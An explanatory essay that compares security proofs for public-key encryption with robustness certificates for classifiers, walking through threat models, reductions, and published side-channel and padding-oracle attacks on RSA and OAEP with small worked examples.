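# Side-channel attacks on provably secure cryptography as a precedent for certified adversarial robustness

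## What a security proof and a robustness certificate each promise

A security proof for an encryption scheme shows that attackers of a stated kind learn essentially nothing about the hidden messages if a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. A robustness certificate for a classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as images into classes) shows that changing an input by less than a stated amount won't change its class. Attackers have broken encryption that had sound proofs by timing the computers that ran it, provoking error messages and measuring power consumption. People who rely on certificates therefore have reason to ask whether certificates could fail in the same way.

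### Threat models and the common form of the two guarantees

Both kinds of proof start from a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) classified the existing definitions of secure encryption by the attacker's goal, such as learning something about a message, and by what the attacker may do to reach it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called for defences in machine learning to specify a threat model too. They argued that without one, a defence's claim is either untestable or easy for anyone to refute. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the stored model or replace the picture with a different one.

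Both fields assume the worst about what the attacker knows. Under Kerckhoffs' principle (1883), designers assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except a small, easily replaced secret, such as an encryption key. A robustness certificate doesn't need even that secret, because it covers every input near a given one, however the attacker found it.

Put side by side, the two guarantees have one logical form:

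*For every attacker in class C, the bad event B happens with probability at most ε.*

A security proof for encryption promises that any program that runs in a feasible amount of time and makes only the permitted queries can guess about the hidden message at most very slightly better than luck would allow. A robustness certificate covers every change to the input up to a certain size and bounds the probability that the predicted class changes. With some methods, that bound is exactly zero.

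Testing cannot show that a guarantee holds for every attacker in C, as a theorem can. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, and an attacker is looking for that failure. But the theorem does not cover attackers outside C, who cause most of the trouble in both fields.

### Encryption and the chosen-ciphertext game

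In public-key encryption, a receiver publishes one key and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to turn a message into a ciphertext, but only the private key can turn it back. Engineers like to picture the ciphertext as a secure envelope. *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) shows that this picture fits the original form of RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, poorly.

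In RSA, Bob's public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. His private key is another exponent d. To encrypt a message m, the sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Bob recovers m by raising that remainder to the power d and again keeping the remainder after dividing by n. For example, if n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 becomes 64, which leaves the remainder 31, and 31 to the seventh power leaves the remainder 4. A real n has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a random message without the private key.

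Even so, the encryption leaks information. An eavesdropper who knows that Alice's order to her stockbroker is "buy", "sell" or "hold" can encrypt all three words and see which ciphertext matches. In a sealed auction, a competitor can multiply Alice's encrypted bid by an encryption of nine tenths and so underbid her by 10% without learning the figure. The third weakness, which matters most here, lets an attacker recover a message that Bob has refused to decrypt. If the ciphertext is 31, she multiplies it by 8, which is the encryption of 2, and gets a remainder of 17. Bob has never seen 17, so he agrees to decrypt it and returns 8. She halves that to get the secret message, 4.

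Cryptographers therefore define security by a game that allows the attacker all of this help and still requires her to lose. In the form that Shoup, in *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security*, set out on slides, it goes like this:

1. A referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker sends ciphertexts of her own making to a decryption oracle (an oracle is anything that answers an attacker's queries) and gets back the message inside each one, or a notice that the ciphertext is invalid.
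3. She names two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of them and hands her the result, called the challenge.
4. She may go on querying the oracle with anything except the challenge itself.
5. She guesses which message the challenge contains.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. Her advantage is twice her probability of winning, minus one, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for certain success. A scheme has chosen-ciphertext security if every feasible attacker's advantage is negligible. Original RSA lacks this security because an attacker can, without using the oracle, encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext she was given. A secure scheme has to mix fresh randomness into each encryption, so that the same message encrypts differently each time.

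The fourth rule looks contrived because an attacker seems unlikely to have a machine that decrypts anything except the one ciphertext she cares about. Bellare and colleagues conceded that the definition seems "rather artificial" when taken literally, but answered that protocols for agreeing on a session key create just such a situation. On the internet, Bob is often a server that tries to decrypt whatever arrives, and an attacker can watch how it reacts. In weaker games, the attacker loses the oracle once she has seen the challenge, or never has it. Bellare and colleagues proved that security in the full game implies each of the five other notions they compared, including non-malleability, the property that rules out the trick with the bids.

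In the game's formal definition, decryption returns either a message or a single symbol meaning "invalid", and the attacker sees only this output. She does not learn how long the decryption took or which of several checks a bad ciphertext failed.

### What a reduction shows

Cryptographers prove the security of a public-key scheme conditionally, by an argument called a reduction, because nobody can yet prove outright that such a scheme defeats every feasible attacker. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) explains a reduction as a wrapper. Given a program P that breaks the scheme, the proof supplies code to put around P, making a new program P′ that solves the underlying problem, for instance recovering random messages from original RSA. If no feasible program can solve that problem, no feasible program can break the scheme either. The delicate part of such proofs is usually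 the oracle, because P′ has to answer P's decryption queries convincingly without the private key.

Bellare thought the phrase "provable security" somewhat misleading and sometimes preferred "reductionist security". A reduction lets people base their confidence in a new scheme, which few have examined, on an old problem that many have tried to solve. Bellare considered the choice of model and definition to be the central step, and that step involves no proof.

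Reductions can also give numerical bounds. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, worked one out for CBC-MAC, which attaches a short tag to a message so that the receiver can check who sent it. CBC-MAC builds on a block cipher, which scrambles data in pieces of fixed length. If an attacker sees tags for q messages of m blocks each, and a block has b bits, her chance of forging a new tag exceeds the insecurity of the cipher by at most 2m²q²/2^b. The standard cipher AES has 128-bit blocks, so a one-kilobyte message is 64 blocks, or 2^6. For a billion such messages, or about 2^30, the bound is 2^(1+12+60−128) = 2^−55, about one chance in 36 quadrillion.

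The CBC-MAC theorem holds for messages that all have the same length. Rogaway noted that CBC-MAC does not work when message lengths vary.

### Adversarial examples, norms and the certified radius

A classifier takes in a list of numbers, which for a photograph are the brightness values of its pixels, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model give a wrong answer. The attacker usually starts from a natural input and looks for another one very close to it that the model gets wrong, on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. Carlini and colleagues mentioned road signs that a self-driving car misreads and malicious files that a virus scanner lets through.

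For years researchers proposed defences and other researchers broke them. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) retold one such sequence in *Position*. Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on altered inputs, stopped single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Defensive distillation countered those, but a newer attack then defeated it. Carlini and colleagues wrote that most papers proposing a defence soon turn out to be wrong. Certification is an attempt to leave this cycle. It replaces evaluation by attack with what *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls "a formal implication": if a point has a certificate, the prediction is constant across a specified set of changes.

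Specifying the set requires a way to measure the size of a change, and researchers mostly use the L-p norms. For example, if the brightness values of a three-pixel image change from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90 to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.90, the differences are +0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, 0.07. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squares, which is 0.05. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one pixel, 0.04. The norms can differ on which of two changes is larger.

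| Change to the three pixels | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.04, 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| +0.04, +0.04, +0.04 | 0.12 | 0.069 | 0.04 |
| +0.05, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A radius means very little unless its norm is stated. A guarantee for every change of L2 size up to 0.05 covers only the first and last rows, while one for every change of L-infinity size up to 0.04 covers only the first two. The two norms differ far more on real images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and shifting every one by 0.04 produces a change of L2 size 15.5.

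The robustness radius of an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the model puts in a different class. In symbols, with F(x) for the predicted class,

r\*(x) = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : F(x′) ≠ F(x) },

where "inf" stands, roughly, for the smallest value. For a large network an exact calculation of r\* is usually out of reach. A certified radius is a number r that somebody has proved to be smaller than r\*, so that every input within distance r gets the same class as x. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists three main ways of obtaining such a lower bound: formal verification of the network, randomized smoothing (a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input), and networks whose design limits how fast their output can change. Because r is only a lower bound, an input with a small certified radius, or with none, may still be hard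 to attack.

A robustness certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, "no matter its source" (*RRISE*, 2026), including dust on a lens, random noise and attacks not yet invented. It holds even if the attacker has unlimited time and computing power, which no public-key encryption scheme can allow. The one qualification applies to randomized smoothing, which computes the radius from a finite sample of noisy copies of the input. There is a small chance ε, fixed in advance, that the computed radius is too large. In the chosen-ciphertext game, ε instead limits how much better than a coin toss the attacker can do.

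### Five ways a guarantee can disappoint

Bellare's article gives an early list of what a security proof leaves open, and most of it also applies to classifiers. Anyone who regretted trusting a proof will have run into one of the following gaps.

1. The proof contains an error. A researcher who drops a factor of one half while deriving a radius will certify changes twice as large as the argument supports.
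2. The assumption is false. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and every result that had assumed it lost its support.
3. The running system is not the object in the proof. A programmer implements a proven scheme with a bug, or a certificate for a network in exact arithmetic accompanies one that rounds its numbers.
4. The attacker acts outside the model. She times Bob's computer, or she rotates a photograph whose certificate covers only small changes to pixel values.
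5. The property proved is not the one wanted. An engineer builds a key exchange, which needs chosen-ciphertext security, on a scheme with a proof only for the game without an oracle.

A robustness certificate shows that a classifier's prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues imagined a model that returns the same class for every input. No change to an input can alter the prediction, so every input earns a certificate, even though the model is useless. People who ask for certification generally want the predictions to be correct as well.

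The second item needs more explanation, because a failed assumption does less visible damage than one might expect. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c above zero. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time has an exponent on the order of n·log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than cn for any positive c, so the hypothesis is false. One theorem that relied on the hypothesis concerns cliques, groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. It says that if the hypothesis holds, finding the largest clique takes exponential time.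 The theorem is still true, but with the hypothesis refuted, it no longer gives a reason to think cliques are hard to find, though they may be exactly as hard to find as everyone supposed. Fortnow made that point about all the consequences of the hypothesis.

No one gained a usable tool, either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. So the assumption behind a guarantee can fail without making attacks any easier. Bellare wrote much the same about cryptography in 1999, saying that when an assumption fails, the proof becomes worthless but an attack does not necessarily follow. Everyday encryption rests on other assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Certificates rest on no hardness assumption,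 so this problem mainly concerns cryptographers.

Only the first of the five can make the theorem false, and it doesn't always, since a faulty argument can reach a true statement. In the other four cases, the theorem is true and somebody suffers a loss anyway. Checking the proof more carefully, even by computer, therefore protects only against the first. Carlini and colleagues drew a rule from the fourth about when an attack counts as breaking a defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes of L2 size up to 1.5, somebody who defeats it with changes measured in L-infinity has not broken it, although they have learned something worth publishing about how useful it is in practice.

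The third and fourth items can be hard to tell apart. A timing attack might count as a fault of the program, since the program takes time to run and the decryption function in the proof does not, or as a step outside the threat model, since the model does not let the attacker observe running time. The two can be separated by comparing the program's outputs with those of the algorithm in the proof. If a bug or a rounding error makes them differ, the proof describes a different system. If every output is correct and the attacker learned what she wanted from the running time, she acted outside the threat model.

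## How running time and power use reveal a secret key

An attacker who times Bob's computer gets information that the chosen-ciphertext game never gives her. In 1996, Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that these timings can be enough to recover Bob's whole private key. Intuitively, they would seem to reveal much less, such as the number of ones in the key's binary form.

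### What counts as a side channel

A side channel is information about a secret that leaks from running a computation rather than from its intended output. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives running time, memory use, variations in power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as examples. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000) introduced the term "side-channel cryptanalysis" for code-breaking that uses data from the implementation.

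The chosen-ciphertext game does not include running time or power use because it treats decryption as a function that assigns a message D(k, c) to each key k and ciphertext c. A real device computes D(k, c) step by step, which takes time T(k, c) and draws a varying current. The proof limits what an attacker can learn from D(k, c), but T(k, c) does not appear in it. Micali and Reyzin, in *Physically Observable Cryptography*, traced the problem to theorists' habit of considering "only abstract notions of computation".

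The small RSA example with n = 33 shows the difference. Bob's private exponent was 7, but 27 would work equally well. The two differ by 20, which is (3 − 1)(11 − 1), and adding a multiple of that number to the exponent never changes the result. A simple way to raise a number to a power is to go through the exponent's binary digits from the left. The computer squares the running result before each digit after the first, and multiplies in the ciphertext whenever the digit is 1. With 7, which is 111 in binary, it needs three multiplications and two squarings. With 27, which is 11011, it needs four of each. Both exponents turn the ciphertext 31 into 4 and agree on every other ciphertext, so any theorem about the decryption function applies equally to both, but someone who can time the computation precisely enough can tell which one was used.

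A mathematical break, unlike a side-channel attack, would work even against a machine that leaked nothing through its running time or power use, since it uses only information available to the attacker in the security model. In September 2026, the blog Schneier on Security (*Entries Tagged "RSA"*, 2026) discussed an attack that forges RSA signatures somewhat faster than factoring the modulus n. The attack took 1,380 years of processor-core time for a 1024-bit n, and it works only on signatures without the usual padding.

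Side-channel attacks also differ from attacks that exploit software bugs. Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks*, gave the example of a buffer overflow, which lets the attacker access the program's memory directly. A side-channel attack needs no such bug and can work even when the program does exactly what its specification requires.

In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the machine until it makes errors. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* that a single erroneous signature can break one common way of implementing RSA. In *SLasH-DSA*, Boy, Purnal and colleagues (2025) forged signatures of SLH-DSA, a new standard meant to withstand quantum computers, by using software alone to flip bits in the memory of ordinary desktop and server hardware.

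Spreitzer and colleagues counted attacks that tamper with a device as "active side-channel attacks", whereas *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) uses "side-channel attack" only for attacks that exploit leakage. The narrower usage is more helpful for working out what a proof covers, because an induced fault makes the device's outputs wrong, while timing the device does not change them.

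### Kocher's timing attack

Kocher's attacker knows the modulus n and the design of Bob's software. She records the ciphertexts he receives and measures how long his software takes to process each one. She never needs to see a decrypted message, and often she doesn't need to create the ciphertexts herself.

By counting multiplications, as with 7 and 27, she would learn only roughly how many ones the exponent contains. She can learn the rest of the key because multiplying two large numbers and finding the remainder takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. If she already knows the first few digits of the exponent, she can repeat Bob's calculation up to that point for every ciphertext. She then knows which numbers his computer will multiply next if the next digit is 1, and can work out how long that should take.

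Kocher began with an extreme case, in which a few multiplications take longer than an entire exponentiation normally does. The attacker picks ciphertexts for which the next multiplication would be this slow. If Bob processes any of them quickly, he must have skipped the multiplication, so the digit is 0. If he is slow every time, the digit is probably 1.

Real differences are far smaller, and finding them takes statistics. Suppose the exponentiation has w steps. The total time is then

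T = e + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_w,

where e covers measurement error and overhead. From each T the attacker subtracts the times she has calculated for the steps she thinks she knows, and looks at the variance of what remains, a measure of how widely it scatters. The times of different steps are practically independent, so their variances add up. If her guess is right, she subtracts a time that really was part of the total, and its share of the scatter disappears. If it is wrong, Bob's machine never did the work she has calculated, and subtracting its duration adds new scatter. With 127 steps outstanding, each contributing one unit, a right guess lowers the variance to 126 units and a wrong one raises it to 128.

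That gap is small, so the attacker needs many timings. If she has j of them, r steps remain after the one she is testing and measurement error is negligible, the right guess leaves the smaller variance with a probability of about

Φ(√(j / 2r)),

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. For 250 timings and 126 remaining steps, this comes to 0.84.

Kocher tested the prediction on RSAREF, a toolkit from RSA Laboratories, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. RSAREF processes two bits of the exponent per step, so a 256-bit exponent takes 128 steps. One modular multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12. A whole exponentiation took about 420,000 microseconds, so the variation in a single multiplication was roughly one part in 35,000 of the total. Kocher divided 5,000 timings into groups of 250 and compared the variance left after subtracting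 the time for a correctly guessed step with the variance left after subtracting the time for a wrongly guessed one. The correct guess left the smaller variance in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5%.

These trials tested only the comparison on which the attack depends, not the recovery of an entire key. At one error in nine, an attacker who had to be right 127 times in a row would almost certainly fail, but she can detect her mistakes and go back. After a wrong digit, all her later calculations concern numbers that Bob's computer never handled, so the variance stops falling. Guessing also gets easier as she proceeds, because fewer unknown steps remain to add noise to the timings. By Kocher's formula, 1,000 timings would raise the initial chance of a correct guess from 0.84 to 0.98. Against RSAREF, the attacker does only about four times as many operations as Bob, not counting those spent on wrong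 guesses.

### Random delays and blinding

The obvious remedy is to make every decryption take the same time, an idea that programmers later developed into constant-time code. Kocher considered this hard to do because compilers and memory caches introduce unintended timing variations. Always doing the multiplication, even when the digit doesn't require it, isn't enough either, because the times of the squarings and later steps still depend on the numbers involved.

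A programmer could instead add a random delay to each answer, but the signal would remain, and the attacker could recover it by averaging more measurements. The number she needs grows with the square of the noise, because averaging a hundred times as many measurements cuts the noise only tenfold. In Kocher's example, the timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and 1,000 of them are enough to break the system. A random delay with a standard deviation of one second makes the noise 100 times larger and raises the requirement to 100² × 1,000, or 10 million. Kocher conceded that most attackers probably couldn't collect that many, but added that cryptographers don't usually consider a factor of 10 million adequate. Legitimate users would also have to wait longer, because the delay would have to average several seconds.

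Blinding is a better defence because it hides the numbers the attacker needs for her calculations. When she wanted Bob to decrypt a ciphertext that he had refused, she multiplied it by the encryption of 2 and halved his answer. Blinding uses the same method to protect Bob. To decrypt 31, his computer picks a secret random number, say 5, and encrypts it, which gives 26. The product of 31 and 26 leaves the remainder 14. The computer raises 14 to the seventh power, gets the remainder 20, and divides by 5 to get the message, 4. The attacker knows that Bob received 31, but the numbers his computer multiplied all derive from 14. Without the 5, she cannot work out how long any step should have taken, and the next decryption uses a different random number.

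According to Kocher, blinding adds two multiplications and two squarings to the roughly 350 operations per exponentiation in the RSAREF test, but it "does not provably prevent timing attacks". A maliciously designed exponentiation routine could have running times that cluster in sharp spikes corresponding to digits of the exponent, whatever the input. Even without malicious design, the average time still reveals the number of ones in the exponent. Bob can hide that number by adding a random multiple of (p − 1)(q − 1) to the exponent for each message, where p and q are the secret primes. For example, he uses 27 for one message and 47 for the next.

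### Power analysis

*Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) examined the electricity that a chip consumes. Transistors draw current when they switch, and which ones switch depends on the data. Anyone who puts a small resistor in a smart card's power line can record the voltage across it, and adequate equipment cost less than $400 at the time. The resulting series of power measurements over one encryption is called a trace.

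Sometimes a single power trace is enough to reveal the key. In a trace from a typical smart card running DES, then a widely used cipher, the cipher's 16 rounds are visible to the naked eye. A closer view shows which branches the program took based on bits of the key. Programmers can hide much of this by writing code whose sequence of instructions doesn't depend on secret values.

Differential power analysis detects effects of the data on power use that are far too small to see in a single trace. The attacker guesses a small part of the key. For each encryption, she calculates one intermediate bit that the chip must have handled if her guess is right. She sorts the traces into two groups by that bit and subtracts one group's average from the other's. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is effectively random, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the traces accumulate. If it is right, the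 difference has spikes at the moments when the chip was handling that bit.

Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, gave figures for a smart card running AES with a 128-bit key. At one point in the first round, the power reading averaged 116.9 units when a particular bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual readings had a standard deviation of about 10, so a single trace reveals little about the bit. But with 4,000 traces, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is only about a third of a unit, which makes a five-unit gap unmistakable. The bit depends on one byte of the message, which the attacker knows, and one byte of the key, for which she tries all 256 values. The correct value, 103, produced large spikes in the difference between the averages.

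The attacker can reuse the same traces for the other 15 bytes, so she tests at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Without the power readings she would face 2^128 possible keys, a 39-digit number. Slight leaks in power use or running time do so much damage because they let her check a few bits of the key at a time. Cipher designers make sure that a nearly correct key is as useless as a completely wrong one, so an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs has to get all 128 bits right together. But power readings come from the middle of the calculation, where a value can depend on only a few bits of the key.

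By 1999 Kocher and colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products, and they judged that the method could break implementations of almost any algorithm. Noise and shielding increase the number of traces an attacker needs, possibly to more than she can collect, but they generally don't eliminate the signal.

Chips without effective protection still leak. *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA* (Waszkiewicz, 2026) tested AES with a 256-bit key on a reprogrammable chip, comparing power and electromagnetic traces for fixed and random inputs, with 20,000 traces per configuration. The power readings differed significantly at 84 points and the electromagnetic readings at 10, so the implementation failed the criteria of the international standard ISO/IEC 17825. This kind of test shows that the readings depend on the data, but it does not recover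 the key.

### Timing a server across a network

Power analysis requires access to the device, or at least to its power supply, but timing attacks can work over a network. In 2003, Brumley and Boneh's *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* demonstrated one against OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for secure web connections. The server was in another building, about half a mile and three routers away from the attacking computer. Until then, many people had believed that timing attacks worked only on smart cards and other small devices, because the many programs running on a web server would mask differences in running time.

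OpenSSL used arithmetic shortcuts that made Kocher's original attack fail. It calculated separately with the two secret primes, and it sometimes had to make an extra subtraction or switch from a fast multiplication routine to a slower one. How often it did so depended on whether the number it was decrypting was just below or just above a multiple of one of the primes. An attacker could therefore submit numbers of her choice, compare the response times to learn whether each guess at a prime was too high or too low, and gradually narrow the range. Once she had one prime, she could divide n by it to get the other and calculate the private key.

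Brumley and Boneh's timing attack recovered a 1024-bit key in roughly two hours with about 1.4 million queries. The timing differences it used were about 0.05% of the total running time. The mathematical attack that took 1,380 core-years on 1024-bit numbers only forges signatures and does not reveal the key.

Small changes to the software had large effects on the measurements. When Brumley and Boneh inserted six do-nothing instructions into their test program, the code after them shifted, and the timing difference for one bit of the prime changed from negative to positive. When they compiled OpenSSL without optimisation, the attack needed fewer than 359,000 queries. They warned developers that a failed timing attack does not show that a program is safe, since the next small patch might make it vulnerable.

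Blinding, which Kocher had proposed in 1996, defeated the attack. OpenSSL already offered it, but common applications did not turn it on. OpenSSL's security advisory of 17 March 2003, *Timing-based attacks on RSA keys*, came with a patch that turned blinding on by default, which slowed the software by a few percent.

Taking away the attacker's clock has proved less reliable. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs thousands of customers' programs inside one process, froze the programs' clock while they were computing to stop them from using it to spy on each other. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, fetched the time over a network connection instead. Even a timer more than 1,200 km away gave them a stable resolution of hundreds of microseconds. With a nearby timer and techniques for magnifying small timing differences, they read an access token from the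 memory of a victim program they had set up, at up to 12 bits per second. The best earlier attack on the service had read two bits per minute. Cloudflare has since added further barriers between customers.

### Schemes with and without proofs

These attacks can work whether or not a scheme has a security proof. Power analysis finds the keys of both DES and AES, which have no reduction behind them. People trust AES because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. Rabin encryption, a relative of RSA, does have a reduction, since anyone who can recover random messages can also factor n. Yet CERT/CC (2003), a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, published a warning from the makers of the Crypto++ library that their RSA and Rabin code might both be open to attacks like Brumley and Boneh's.

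Better padding, even with a proof of chosen-ciphertext security, would not have protected the OpenSSL server either. The server must raise the attacker's number to the secret power before it can check the padding, and the attacker times that step.

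## Proven encryption schemes broken by attacks outside the model

A server can also leak information when it checks the padding, after it has raised the attacker's number to the secret power. The attacker learns how or when a decryption failed, and can piece together a message from many such failures without learning the private key. If the scheme has a security proof, this attack is outside the proof's model. It uses an observation that the threat model doesn't give the attacker, so the theorem remains true. Such attacks have succeeded against the RSA padding scheme OAEP and against TLS and SSH, the protocols that protect web traffic and remote logins.

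### Bleichenbacher's attack on the older RSA padding

Version 1.5 of the PKCS #1 standard, issued in 1993, specifies how to pad a message before encrypting it with RSA. The padded block starts with two fixed bytes, 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte that marks the end of the padding, and the message. The receiver rejects any ciphertext that does not decrypt to a block of this form.

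In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker can decrypt a message just by watching which ciphertexts a server rejects. The attacker chooses a number s and multiplies an intercepted ciphertext so that it decrypts to s times the original message, modulo the RSA modulus n. If the server accepts the format, the decrypted value starts with the bytes 0 and 2, so it lies in a known, narrow range. Only some values of the original message are compatible with this, and each further acceptance excludes more of them until one is left.

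The attack uses most of its queries to get the first acceptances. For a typical key, Bleichenbacher put the chance that a random number has the right form at about 0.18 × 2^−16, or one in 364,000. The attacker needs about three acceptances at these odds, which takes 1.1 million queries. After that she knows enough to choose multipliers that succeed about once in eleven tries, and the rest of the attack takes only about 11,000 queries. Bleichenbacher therefore estimated roughly a million queries for a 1024-bit key. In tests on a simulated server, not an existing product, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million queries for 512-bit and 1024-bit keys.

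Some real servers gave the answers the attack needed. SSL, the predecessor of TLS, makes the client prove at the end of the opening exchange that it knows the secret it encrypted. An attacker can't do that, but by then she has already seen whether the server rejected the format. Hal Finney examined three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher. One checked only the format. Another made all the checks but sent different alerts for different failures, which still allowed the attack. Only the third revealed nothing the attacker could use.

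The attacker used less help than the chosen-ciphertext game allows, since she never saw a decrypted message. The old padding therefore lacks chosen-ciphertext security, and its failure contradicts no proof. Bleichenbacher recommended replacing it with a scheme that had a security proof. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published OAEP in 1994, and version 2.0 of PKCS #1 adopted it in 1998. *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA* (Pointcheval, 2002) calls OAEP the "natural successor" to the old padding.

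### The gap in the OAEP proof

OAEP hides the structure of the message before RSA is applied. The sender appends a fixed number k₁ of zero bits to the message m, picks a random seed r, and uses two hash functions, G and H, to compute

s = (m, 0…0) ⊕ G(r)  and  t = r ⊕ H(s).

The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of one string wherever the other string has a 1, so doing it twice with the same second string restores the original. The sender then uses RSA to encrypt s and t together. The receiver recovers s and t, uses them to find r, and unmasks the message. He outputs m if the k₁ zeros are in place and "Reject" otherwise.

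An attacker who alters a ciphertext blindly will almost always destroy the zeros, which reappear by chance with probability only 2^−k₁. Bellare and Rogaway concluded that anyone able to produce a valid ciphertext must already know the message in it, so a decryption oracle would give an attacker no new information. They called this property plaintext awareness and proved it in the random oracle model, which treats G and H as truly random functions that everyone, including the attacker, can use only by querying them.

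The 1994 security proof for OAEP considered an attacker who builds ciphertexts from scratch. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker also has the challenge, a valid ciphertext that someone else made, and can try to modify it. Shoup pointed out in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) that nobody had proved OAEP secure against this. The 1994 proof established security only in the weaker game, where the attacker loses access to the decryption oracle after seeing the challenge.

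The gap cannot be closed for OAEP in general. Bellare and Rogaway meant it to work with any trapdoor permutation, a scrambling function that only the holder of the private key can reverse. Shoup imagined one that leaves s readable and scrambles only t, but lets anyone flip chosen bits of t without knowing t. The attacker flips some bits in the message part of s. She calculates how this changes H(s) and flips the corresponding bits of t, so that the seed r stays the same. The zeros are also unchanged, so she now has a valid encryption of the secret message with a few known bits flipped. The oracle must decrypt it because it isn't the challenge, and she flips the bits back to recover the message.

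Shoup constructed such a permutation in an artificial setting but could not show that one exists in the ordinary sense. His construction was enough to rule out any proof of the standard kind, which uses the attacker and the permutation without relying on how they work internally.

The scheme survived in practice because RSA doesn't leave s readable. Shoup sketched a proof for RSA with exponent 3, and concluded that RSA-OAEP is secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, by Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, then proved chosen-ciphertext security for every exponent, still in the random oracle model. The proof needs a stronger assumption about the permutation, that recovering s alone is hard. For RSA this follows from the usual assumption, because anyone who could recover s could recover the whole input. The 2004 journal version explains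 why the stronger assumption suffices. Unless the attacker has found the challenge's s and queried H on it, she has almost no chance of building a new valid ciphertext without making the queries that reveal its contents.

The repaired theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. If an attacker makes q_G queries to G and q_H queries to H, the reduction converts her attack into a program against RSA that needs up to about q_G × q_H additional RSA encryptions. With 2^60 queries to each hash function, the program needs 2^120 encryptions, far more work than factoring a 1024-bit n by known methods. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such an attack, since the resulting program would be slower than known ways of breaking RSA. Boldyreva, in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, noted that the guarantee is even weaker when an attacker has many challenge ciphertexts, as she would in practice.

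No attack on RSA-OAEP came out of any of this, and Shoup stressed that his results did not imply one.

### Manger's attack on OAEP decoders

James Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* describes an attack that would work just as well if OAEP's original security proof had been complete. Shoup found a missing step in that proof, which other cryptographers supplied for RSA. Although the two results have little in common, people sometimes cite them as one failure of OAEP, perhaps because both appeared at CRYPTO 2001.

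The decryption algorithm in the proof returns "Reject" for every failure, but a decoder that follows PKCS #1 version 2.0 can fail in two places. The standard makes the padded block one byte shorter than the modulus n, so the decrypted number should start with a zero byte. If the number is too large to fit, the decoder stops. Otherwise, it removes the masks and checks the padding, where an altered ciphertext almost certainly fails. An attacker who can tell these failures apart learns whether the decrypted number was below a known threshold.

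This single bit is enough because the attacker can also ask about multiples of the message. In the small RSA example with n = 33, suppose Bob's decoder returns a size error whenever a decrypted number is 8 or more. The attacker has the ciphertext of 4 and knows only that the message lies between 0 and 7. She multiplies the message by 2, working on the ciphertext as before, and gets a size error, so the message is at least 4. She then multiplies it by 17. The candidates 4, 5, 6 and 7 would give 2, 19, 3 and 20 modulo 33, and she gets no size error, which leaves 4 and 6. Finally, she multiplies the message by 6, which would turn these into 24 and 3. She gets a size error, so the message is 4.

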